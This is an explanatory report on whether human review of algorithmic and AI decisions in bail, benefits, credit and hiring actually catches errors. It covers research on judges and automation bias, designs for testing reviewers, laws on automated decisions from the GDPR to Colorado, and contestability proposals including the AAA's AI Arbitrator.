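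Judges who received the assessment followed it 70% of the time, but they would have made many of the same decisions without it, so its influence can only be measured by comparison with the control group. That comparison showed no significant difference in how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or were strict with people who would not have. Overriding the tool was probably often sensible in this trial, because its recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges did, mainly by imposing cash bail unnecessarily.

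The way a score is presented can matter more than the score. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on Kentucky judges whose bail decisions changed when the state added recommendations to its risk predictions, although the predictions stayed the same. Public pressure also matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants barely changed. They may have followed the algorithm because doing so was easier to defend in public.

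A caseworker is probably more like a Robodebt employee than a judge. She has less status and less time than a judge, and her manager can see how many files she closes. The reassuring findings about judges are therefore weak evidence about caseworkers.

### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

A reviewer who often disagrees with the system avoids automation bias but may still make its decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in one American city, where judges saw a risk score, a release recommendation and other reports on each defendant. Because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides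 were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Both groups of judges had information beyond the score, but only the better judges seem to have used it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. This account of the better judges' success is tentative because the study covered just 62 judges, only about six of whom were in the better group.

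Selective overriding can also be unfair. In Virginia, judges were more lenient than the sentencing recommendations towards defendants who were married or employed, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Green cites several studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But the field trial found no significant effects on errors by race or gender. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial's preliminary data, had found hints that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. Whether human discretion increases or reduces disparities seems to depend on who exercises it, so a deployer can't assume a person will correct a model's bias.

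### Better than the human, or better than the machine?

Two meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their 2026 analysis covers 420 papers, all on generative AI, the kind that wrote Hale's draft. Both use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

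| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row shows that AI helps people, and vendors can fairly cite it, but it doesn't show that people are good at correcting AI. Testing that requires comparing the human-AI combination with the AI system alone, and the result depends on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when the human was better (+0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

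In one set of experiments from that analysis, the AI system was 73% accurate at identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's advice were 69% accurate. For bird photographs, the AI system was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with advice. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI system.

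Nobody knows which of these cases Hale's county resembles, because there is no record of correct decisions to compare the model and the caseworkers against. The experiments may also underestimate what a good reviewer could add. In laboratory studies of risk tools, participants usually see the same recorded facts as the algorithm, so they can't contribute the kind of information a call to Hale would provide.

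The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI systems handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain it. But it fits a sensible arrangement in which the model adds up the points and the caseworker checks whether the answers are true. The analysis's exact figures should be read with some caution, because only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes included a test of the AI system alone, and AI agents extracted the data with limited human checking.

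### Why people want a human anyway

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose which of two imaginary hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which safeguards it offered.

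| Change to the system | Increase in its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
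| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Participants valued an appeal about the same at every error rate. If they valued it only because it corrects errors, they should have valued it more when there were more errors. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, an appeals process that reversed half of the wrongful rejections would help 50 people at an error rate of 10% and 150 at 30%. The researchers had decided in advance that a change of up to five points would be negligible, and the change for appeals was within three. The advantage of having a human decide didn't grow with the error rate either: it was 28.5 points at the lowest rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest.

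These results fit the relational account, which holds that people value a procedure partly for what it implies about their standing. The results could also arise if participants doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes, or took the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Participants were also choosing between imaginary systems, with no real consequences for them, and the study did not specify how long an appeal would take or how often it succeeded.

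The preference for a human is not evidence that the human corrects errors. Nobody in the study reviewed an application. Each system's description stated its share of wrongful rejections, whoever made the decision, so participants who took it at face value had no reason to expect a human to reduce that share. When AI screens applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects and can't reverse those rejections. Participants still valued this arrangement only three points less than one in which the human sees everyone, and that gap didn't grow with the error rate. An employer could therefore gain most of the approval that comes with a human decider while giving the applicants rejected by the AI no protection from its screening.

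### Green's critique and the reply to it

Ben Green thinks that this kind of reassurance does real damage. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or too rigid for the decision.
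2. They respond by requiring a person who can override it.
3. People cannot reliably tell when to override an algorithm.
4. The original problems therefore remain, but the algorithm now looks safe enough to use.
5. When it causes harm, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the mistake, not on those who chose the system.

A case in Detroit illustrates the last step. After police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed poor work by the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but he holds the people who bought and sold such a system more responsible. Hale's county could likewise blame a caseworker for missing the bad days, even though the county wrote the form, which had no question about them.

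Green's argument also applies to the *Loomis* ruling, which allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion. He argues that if the court would not have trusted the tool on its own, there was little evidence to justify trusting it because a judge oversaw its use.

The usual reply is that these failures come from badly designed review. The third step is indeed too strong as a general claim. About a tenth of the bail judges improved on the algorithm, and people who are better than an AI system at a task tend to do better still with its help. Green himself mentions a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also calls the limits of human oversight an open empirical question and thinks better design could improve oversight somewhat.

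These examples show only that review can work, but a deployer needs to know whether its own review does. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned oversight is effective, and to win public approval before using the system. This seems reasonable for a county that wants to cut people's care. The requirement could sometimes be too strict, since a tool might improve decisions on average even if reviewers rarely catch its mistakes. In that case, the agency should justify the tool by its results and stop presenting the reviewers as a safeguard.

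### Four designs for review

An effective design has to make reviewers less dependent on the output, or measure how well they catch mistakes, and preferably both.

| Design | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | A view that the score and draft did not influence | Errors in the file itself |
| Blind second review | Two views that did not influence each other | Errors that mislead both reviewers |
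| Seeded test cases | The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
| Tracking overrides | Patterns by reviewer, type of case and group of people | Whether each override was right |

The caseworker's provisional view shows whether she had grounds of her own, and it may also lead to better decisions. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion can improve the joint result. A devil's advocate, by contrast, challenges a view after the person has formed it. The EDPS recommends asking for a preliminary decision only for tasks that aren't urgent, which would include Hale's yearly renewal. A difference between the caseworker's first view and the draft is a good reason to telephone Hale.

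A second reviewer can work in sequence, checking the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, without knowing it. Suppose each reviewer alone catches 60% of mistakes. If they work in parallel and their oversights are unrelated, both miss 16% of mistakes. If they work in sequence, and seeing a colleague's approval reduces the second reviewer's success rate to 15%, both miss 34%. Parallel review takes more work, since the second reviewer must start from the beginning and someone has to settle disagreements. It also fails when both reviewers rely on the same wrongly ticked box. For a large cut, the county might do better to have the second reviewer visit or call the person affected instead of rereading the file.

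Seeded test cases come from airport security. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught each one. The county could do the same with invented files, such as one with a form stating that someone can cook and a doctor's letter stating that they can't. This method is especially valuable for home care, where correct outcomes are so hard to check, because the county knows what the reviewer should have noticed.

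If a caseworker caught 10 of 40 planted mistakes, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%, so the county could judge its caseworkers more reliably as a group than individually. Good results would also be weak evidence that caseworkers catch mistakes like Hale's, where a reviewer has to read last year's records to find anything that contradicts the tick. The county should therefore plant some errors that a reviewer can find only by looking beyond the form.

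Counting how often reviewers override the model takes the least work of any test of human review, but the result is the easiest to misread. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. Some guidance treats agreement this high as a sign that the human role is only nominal, but the rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. A perfect reviewer would override the 50 wrong ones and leave no mistakes. A reviewer who overrode 50 decisions at random would correct two or three mistakes and create 47 or 48 new ones, for a total of about 95. Both reviewers agree with the model 95% of the time. A minimum override rate would therefore encourage reviewers to disagree more often without helping them recognize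 when the model is wrong.

Records of overrides are more useful when the county combines them with the other designs. It could have a second reviewer examine a random sample of overrides and agreements without knowing which were which. It could also check whether caseworkers restore hours more often for people who write fluent letters than for people with the same needs who don't. The EDPS warns that sampling protects only people whose files are chosen, and usually finds mistakes after they have taken effect. For someone like Hale, who would lose 12 hours of care a week, a full review should come before the cut.

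## Which decisions the law's safeguards cover

Many laws on automated decisions protect people only when a machine decides alone, or nearly alone. Because a caseworker signed the letter, the law may require much less than a full review before the cut, though a full review would be good practice. If Hale's county can show that a human decided, the protections do not apply, so the county has a reason to keep a signature on the letter however little the caseworker does.

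### The word "solely"

The best-known law of this kind is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

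Hale's county is American, but suppose for now that it is in the EU. The nurse's form contains health data, so if software had cut Hale's care with nobody involved, Article 22 would require a law that allowed this and protected her rights. Article 22 does not require such a law if the caseworker made the decision.

Hale would keep the GDPR rights that apply to all personal data. She could see the nurse's answers and her score, and have the tick for meals corrected if it was inaccurate. But these rights would not require the county to reconsider her hours after correcting the form.

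European data protection authorities have long warned that deployers can't avoid Article 22 by involving a human in name only. Their guidance requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. This requirement settles easy cases, such as an employee who can't override the software. It is less helpful for a caseworker who could change the result but hardly ever does.

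### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) considered a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

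If SCHUFA was right, it owed OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her a useful one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU thought this would leave a gap in the law and let companies circumvent Article 22. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract.

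The CJEU also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

The meaning of "strongly" is still vague. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's statement that lenders refuse applicants with low scores in almost all cases. A lender that often approves people with low scores might therefore fall outside the ruling, even if it used the same scores.

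Hale's case differs from OQ's in two ways. Her county both calculates the score and uses it, so nobody can claim that someone else holds the information. Her score also measures present need, whereas SCHUFA's predicts future payments. But the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include any act with a similarly significant effect on someone, and losing 12 hours of care a week is surely significant. If caseworkers nearly always follow the band, a court could well treat the score as the decision.

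Suppose 400 people dropped a band last year and caseworkers cut the care of 392 of them. That looks like "almost all cases", but the county could reply that its caseworkers read the files and agreed with the scores. Their provisional views would help test this claim. If they wanted to cut care in 390 of the files before seeing the scores, the scores made little difference. If they wanted to cut it in only 250, at least 142 people lost hours after a caseworker changed her mind. Hale can't make this argument without the county's records, and the county may not have kept any.

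Awkwardly, the test also gives Hale more protection if caseworkers sign without reading. The county then owes her human intervention, a chance to contest the decision and an explanation. If they read the files but usually follow the score, it owes her none of these under Article 22, even if the score changed the outcome in her case. Automation bias affects people who really do decide, so their decisions need safeguards too, although defenders of the narrow test can fairly say that software plays some part in almost every office decision and that the law has to stop somewhere.

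### An explanation that helps someone object

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because she was rated not creditworthy in an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, and explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

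An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK went to court again, and the case reached the CJEU, which ruled more than five years after the first decision.

The CJEU held that someone subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This right is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

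The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation to be faithful to the assessment that was made. The account CK received did not match the assessment that lost her the contract, and Hale's two paragraphs have a similar defect. A letter stating that a different answer about meals would have kept her at 32 hours would probably meet the CJEU's standard. The CJEU did not say how a deployer should choose among such statements when many are true.

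A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Disclosure to a regulator or court is a sensible compromise compared with the American cases on secret scores, because a judge can at least check whether the secret matches the explanation, but the person can't argue against material that only the judge has read.

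The right to this explanation still depends on Article 22. If Hale's caseworker made the decision herself, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't help Hale.

### Laws that also cover assisted decisions

Some newer laws keep a narrow test. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules for significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, UK deployers have been able to make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits remain for health data. To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, a deployer must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics.

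California's regulations cover systems that replace, or substantially replace, human decisions. A business falls outside them if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. This test is more exact than "meaningful", but it still gives the business an incentive to show that its employees read the files.

Other laws also apply when a human decides with a machine's help:

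- Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people for public benefits or credit.
- The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, when an automated system takes or supports a decision about them.
- Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a system assists or replaces the judgment of federal officials. Its requirements increase with the impact of the decision.
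- Colorado's law covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people.

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem by letting users complain when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, regardless of whether a person or a machine made the decision. Users can therefore use their rights without knowing how the platform works.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies if a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Hale's score clearly meets that test. But the act makes a large exception for tools used "solely" to summarise, draft or organise information for human review. The county could argue that its language model only drafts, although at present the model also recommends a result.

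Colorado's law seems to suit Hale well in covering public benefits, including renewals, but it regulates a "person doing business in Colorado", which may well not include a county. It also exempts many organisations subject to federal health privacy law from most of its requirements, and a home care programme might be one of them.

Article 86 is limited because the AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. If county officials chose the points on Hale's checklist by hand, the law may cover the language model's recommendation but not the score. Hale could then demand an explanation of the recommendation but not of the score it was based on.

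### Rights that are not yet usable

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the digital omnibus package, postponed them shortly before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

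The omnibus did not change or postpone Article 86 itself, so the right to an explanation formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The postponement also affects deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Without that notice, Hale might not know there was an AI system to ask about.

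The AI Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030, but private deployers have no such deadline. A bank that keeps using an old credit model without significant changes might therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one.

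The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, but the amendment had not become law by mid-2026. The law firm Steptoe describes the proposal as a significant change to the EU's approach to automated decisions. It would, among other things, let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, shows that national governments were still revising the wider proposal. Negotiators had already reached a provisional agreement on the part about the AI Act on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

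Other rights are also not yet fully in effect. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications to take effect and had not received them by the end of 2025.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that it was due to start on 30 June 2026 and that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April. The governor signed the replacement law on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. California's regulations are already in force, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

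### The laws compared

The table leaves out many exceptions, and its "hearing" column includes chances to respond after the decision.

| Law | Trigger | Notice | Hearing | Reasons | Review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | That automated decisions take place, and their logic | A right to express a view, with no set time | Explanation of the procedure actually applied | By the deployer | Regulator, court, compensation |
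| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system's output | Separate duty, from December 2027 | None | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | Complaint to a regulator |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated system takes or supports a decision about a worker | Which systems the platform uses | Discussion with a contact person afterwards | In writing for serious decisions, by the day they take effect | Reply within two weeks; only a human may close an account | Correction or compensation |
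| Digital Services Act | Platform restricts content or an account | Any use of automation | Complaint within six months | Facts and grounds | Staff must supervise complaints | Reversal; outside dispute body; court |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Representations about the decision | Information about the logic on request | By the deployer | Regulator, court, compensation |
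| Canada's directive | System assists or replaces a federal official's judgment | Before the decision | None added | More detail for higher-impact decisions | Human makes the final decision at the top two impact levels | Existing appeals |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 15 | AI significantly affects human rights | That one is dealing with an AI system, where appropriate | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states |
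| Colorado | System materially influences a decision in a listed field | Before use; a public notice is enough | None beforehand | Description of the system's role within 30 days | Where commercially reasonable | Correction of data; attorney general |
| California | Business's system replaces or largely replaces human decisions | Before use | None; the person may opt out | The logic and its effect, on request | Appeal, if offered in place of the opt-out | State authorities |

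Laws that the table describes in similar words can differ greatly. In Canada the official has to take part in a high-impact decision before it is final, while under the GDPR a person might not get involved until someone complains. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Colorado offers human review but no right to opt out. California lets people opt out unless the business offers an appeal to a human. If the bank considering Hale's loan chose to offer the appeal, the system would still decide first and Hale would have to object afterwards.

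### What legislators copy and what they leave out

Legislators copy notice and reasons from legal procedure more readily than any other guarantees, and nearly every law in the table requires some of each. They are also the easiest to provide, since software can send everyone the same notice and fill in an explanation from the file. Colorado lets a deployer meet its duty of advance notice with a prominent public notice, such as a link on a website. Hale might therefore learn about the score only from the letter that follows the cut, up to 30 days later.

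Human review is also a common safeguard, but its requirements vary between laws. Colorado has one of the more careful definitions. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind it. The law does not specify how much time she needs, or require her to be independent of the deployer, who chooses her. Deployers also only have to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so people with small claims could get little review.

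Colorado's right to correct data has a similar limit. It covers inaccurate facts, but deployers don't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Hale could have the nurse's tick corrected if it is a factual record. But if it is the nurse's professional opinion of what Hale can do, the county could refuse, and Hale would have to rely on the review.

None of these laws expressly requires a deployer to hear someone before deciding against them. The GDPR comes closest by giving people a right to express their point of view, but a deployer can wait until after the decision to hear it. Nor does any of them expressly require the deployer to keep the old arrangement in place during a challenge, so Hale could go months with 12 fewer hours of help a week even if she wins her review.

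An independent reviewer is almost as rare. Most of the laws let people go to a regulator or court, but both are slow for a dispute about home care, as CK found in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. Only the Digital Services Act provides an outside body for ordinary disputes, and that body's decisions don't bind the platform.

The new rights in Colorado's law also mean little unless they are enforced, and only the attorney general can enforce them. People can't sue over violations. Before acting, he must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The law will apply for only half of that year, but this is still very little for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing, insurance and public benefits throughout the state.

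Cost probably explains most of these omissions. Deployers buy automated systems largely to save staff time, and hearings use up the time saved. A more respectable explanation is that legislators expect older laws to fill the gaps. In Hale's case they may be right. If Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for her care, federal rules generally entitle her to at least ten days' notice before a cut. If she asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, her hours of care generally continue until someone has decided her case. These rules apply whether a person or a machine proposed the cut, so she doesn't have to prove how much the caseworker relied on the score.

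Older law also gives her some protection when she applies for a loan, since American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Job applicants have much less protection. Discrimination law covers them, but private employers have rarely had to give them a hearing or even reasons. If a screening system rejects an applicant because it misread her work history, there is usually no older procedure for correcting the mistake before someone else gets the job.

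## Designs for a complete procedure

A new procedure for job applicants or benefit claimants needs more than a list of rights, because each guarantee depends on the others. A hearing helps Hale little if her notice left out the meals answer, and a reviewer can't tell what went wrong if nobody recorded what the caseworker saw. Several proposals therefore combine the guarantees into one process, and an American arbitration body now offers such a process for real disputes.

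### Hearings about a computer's decision

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron examined American agencies that had automated decisions about welfare benefits, child support and air travel. The expected savings were large. Texas, for example, projected that it could cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. But people who lost benefits often received notices too vague to answer. Systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct how they reached a result. Hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right.

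Her proposal answers these problems in three steps:

1. The system keeps an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules it applied at each step, and the agency uses the log to write a notice that the person can answer.
2. The agency trains hearing officers about automation bias and makes clear to them that the system can be wrong.
3. An officer who relies on the system's output explains that reliance in detail in the written decision.

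Citron was also concerned about rules that nobody had adopted. Programmers routinely change a rule when they translate it into code, often without meaning to, and the public never sees the new version. Agencies may also prefer rules that are easy to code. In Massachusetts, information technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Hale's form may have a similar history, since a yes-or-no question about meals is easier to score than one about how often she can cook. A single hearing rarely uncovers such a flaw, so Citron wanted agencies to look for faults themselves. She called this an "inquisitorial model of quality control" that would partly replace adversarial hearings.

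Training is probably the weakest of the three steps, since even experienced radiologists follow wrong suggestions. An officer can also meet the duty to explain with a stock sentence saying that the score seemed reliable. The audit trail is more dependable because software can keep it in every case. Citron points out that anything more ambitious faces an obstacle in American courts, which decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing a safeguard's benefit against its cost, a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Hiring an expert to explain a system's logic is expensive in the first case, but the benefit is spread across everyone the system gets wrong, so a court that considers one claimant would probably refuse to require it. Agencies are also unlikely to pay for one voluntarily. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron wrote with the law professor Ryan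 Calo, many of them automated because they were short of money.

Constitutional due process binds only government, so it gives Hale no claim against her bank. In *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued that companies should owe people something similar, which they called procedural data due process. They were mainly concerned with companies that infer sensitive facts from harmless data, such as a pregnancy from a shopping history. Limits on data collection miss this practice because nobody collected the sensitive fact. Their procedure has three parts:

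- A company that uses predictions to make decisions about people tells them what it predicts and where the data come from.
- A person can examine the evidence and the logic, and correct the record. If the logic is a trade secret, a trusted third party can inspect it instead.
- A neutral arbiter, independent of the company, settles the dispute.

Under this procedure, Hale would learn that the bank had used her card payments to predict whether she would repay, and she could show that two of the missed payments were somebody else's. In the same year, *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argued that regulators should also be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, which would help detect flaws that no single file reveals.

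Crawford and Schultz offered a legal framework, not a working system. The main objection is that companies make thousands of small predictions about each person, and nobody could read a notice about every one. The procedure seems workable only for decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Later laws have mostly covered only such decisions, but they have rarely included the neutral arbiter, the part a company would find hardest to control.

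### Building the challenge into the system

Designers have tried to start before a system decides anything. The poster *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) sets out what each group should be able to do. Developers build in safeguards that limit both the system and its operators. Operators can correct or override the system's decisions. Decision subjects get explanations, a way to request human intervention and tools to examine the system. Outside organisations can use the same tools on behalf of individuals or groups.

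The deployer also has work to do at each stage. Before development, it sets criteria the system has to meet. During design, it invites people with conflicting interests to argue about what the system should do, and uses their disagreements to improve it. After launch, it monitors the system for bias and misuse, and feeds corrections and appeals back into development. Hale's complaint about the meals question could therefore lead the deployer to improve that question.

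One built-in safeguard on the poster is a "second adversarial system". The legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren had proposed a version for online platforms in 2020. When a platform's filter is about to remove a video for breach of copyright, a second algorithm representing the public interest, for example in fair use, would assess the same video. If the two disagreed, the removal would need another look. In Hale's county, a second model could check every proposed cut for signs that the person still needs the care. This would take less staff time than a debate, because a caseworker would need to step in only when the two systems disagreed.

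But the second model would need records besides the nurse's form, such as last year's file with the dropped pans. Someone other than the county should build that model or set its standard, because a county that saves money on every cut has a reason to choose one that challenges cuts weakly.

Alfrink's group applied a provisional version of the framework to camera cars, which photograph city streets. They made a concept video and discussed it with 17 civil servants, so the study shows how officials react to the idea but doesn't test whether people can get wrong decisions changed. The framework is also hard to enforce as a whole, because it lists many good practices without setting a minimum. A deployer could hold design workshops and publish documentation, which are fairly cheap, but leave its staff no time to answer complaints.

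A workshop in January 2024 produced more specific advice for American government agencies. The participants included officials, technology companies, researchers and lawyers for people who had lost benefits. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it began to assess her needs with an automated process. As Lawfare reports, the organisers drew 17 recommendations from the discussion. In order of when an agency would act on them, the main ones are:

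1. Tell the public before deciding to use AI, and consult the people it will affect while developing the system.
2. Reject techniques that are incompatible with contestability.
3. Write contestability into the purchase contract, and stop vendors from using trade secrecy to frustrate challenges.
4. Test the challenge process with realistic cases before launch, and make sure that nobody ends up worse off than under the old system.
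5. Give each person a notice that they can understand and act on.

The third step would probably have made the most difference in Houston, where the school district could not explain its teachers' scores because the vendor kept the method secret. An agency has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. The fourth step is unusual because it tests the remedy as well as the model. Hale's county could ask 20 volunteers to play claimants whose files contain known errors, then count how many get the errors corrected and how long it takes. If only the volunteers with legal training succeeded, the county would know that its process was too difficult.

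The obvious weakness is that agencies can ignore the advice. The organisers wrote it partly to add detail to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They also give no test for which techniques are incompatible with contestability, so an agency that wants a particular model can argue that the model is compatible.

### An AI arbitrator in operation

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the decision, called an award, usually binds them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) compares the AAA with two other arbitration bodies that have published frameworks for AI, and finds that the AAA has gone the furthest.

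The scheme is for disputes between two parties that a decider can resolve from documents alone. In American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published before the launch, the AAA excluded cases with live witnesses or complex factual issues. It has since added commercial disputes to construction ones. Both parties must consent. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its current description of the process, a case goes as follows:

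1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree and answer. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the fee back and the AAA's ordinary rules apply to any case that its contract sends there.
2. The parties take turns to file arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each filing. The AI system summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and that party checks the summary and can edit it.
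3. The system writes an account of the whole case, including a timeline and the key issues. The parties comment on it for the human arbitrator.
4. The human arbitrator reviews the account and the comments, and can edit the system's summaries of the key issues. The system picks this person from the AAA's list, but the AAA replaces anyone a party objects to for bias, lack of independence or lack of diligence.
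5. The system analyses each issue, and the human can comment on the analysis. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The human approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

This process has two advantages over Hale's. The parties can catch misreadings before anyone relies on them, and the human can influence the list of issues before a draft exists. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the second advantage as the human confirming the structure of the legal analysis.

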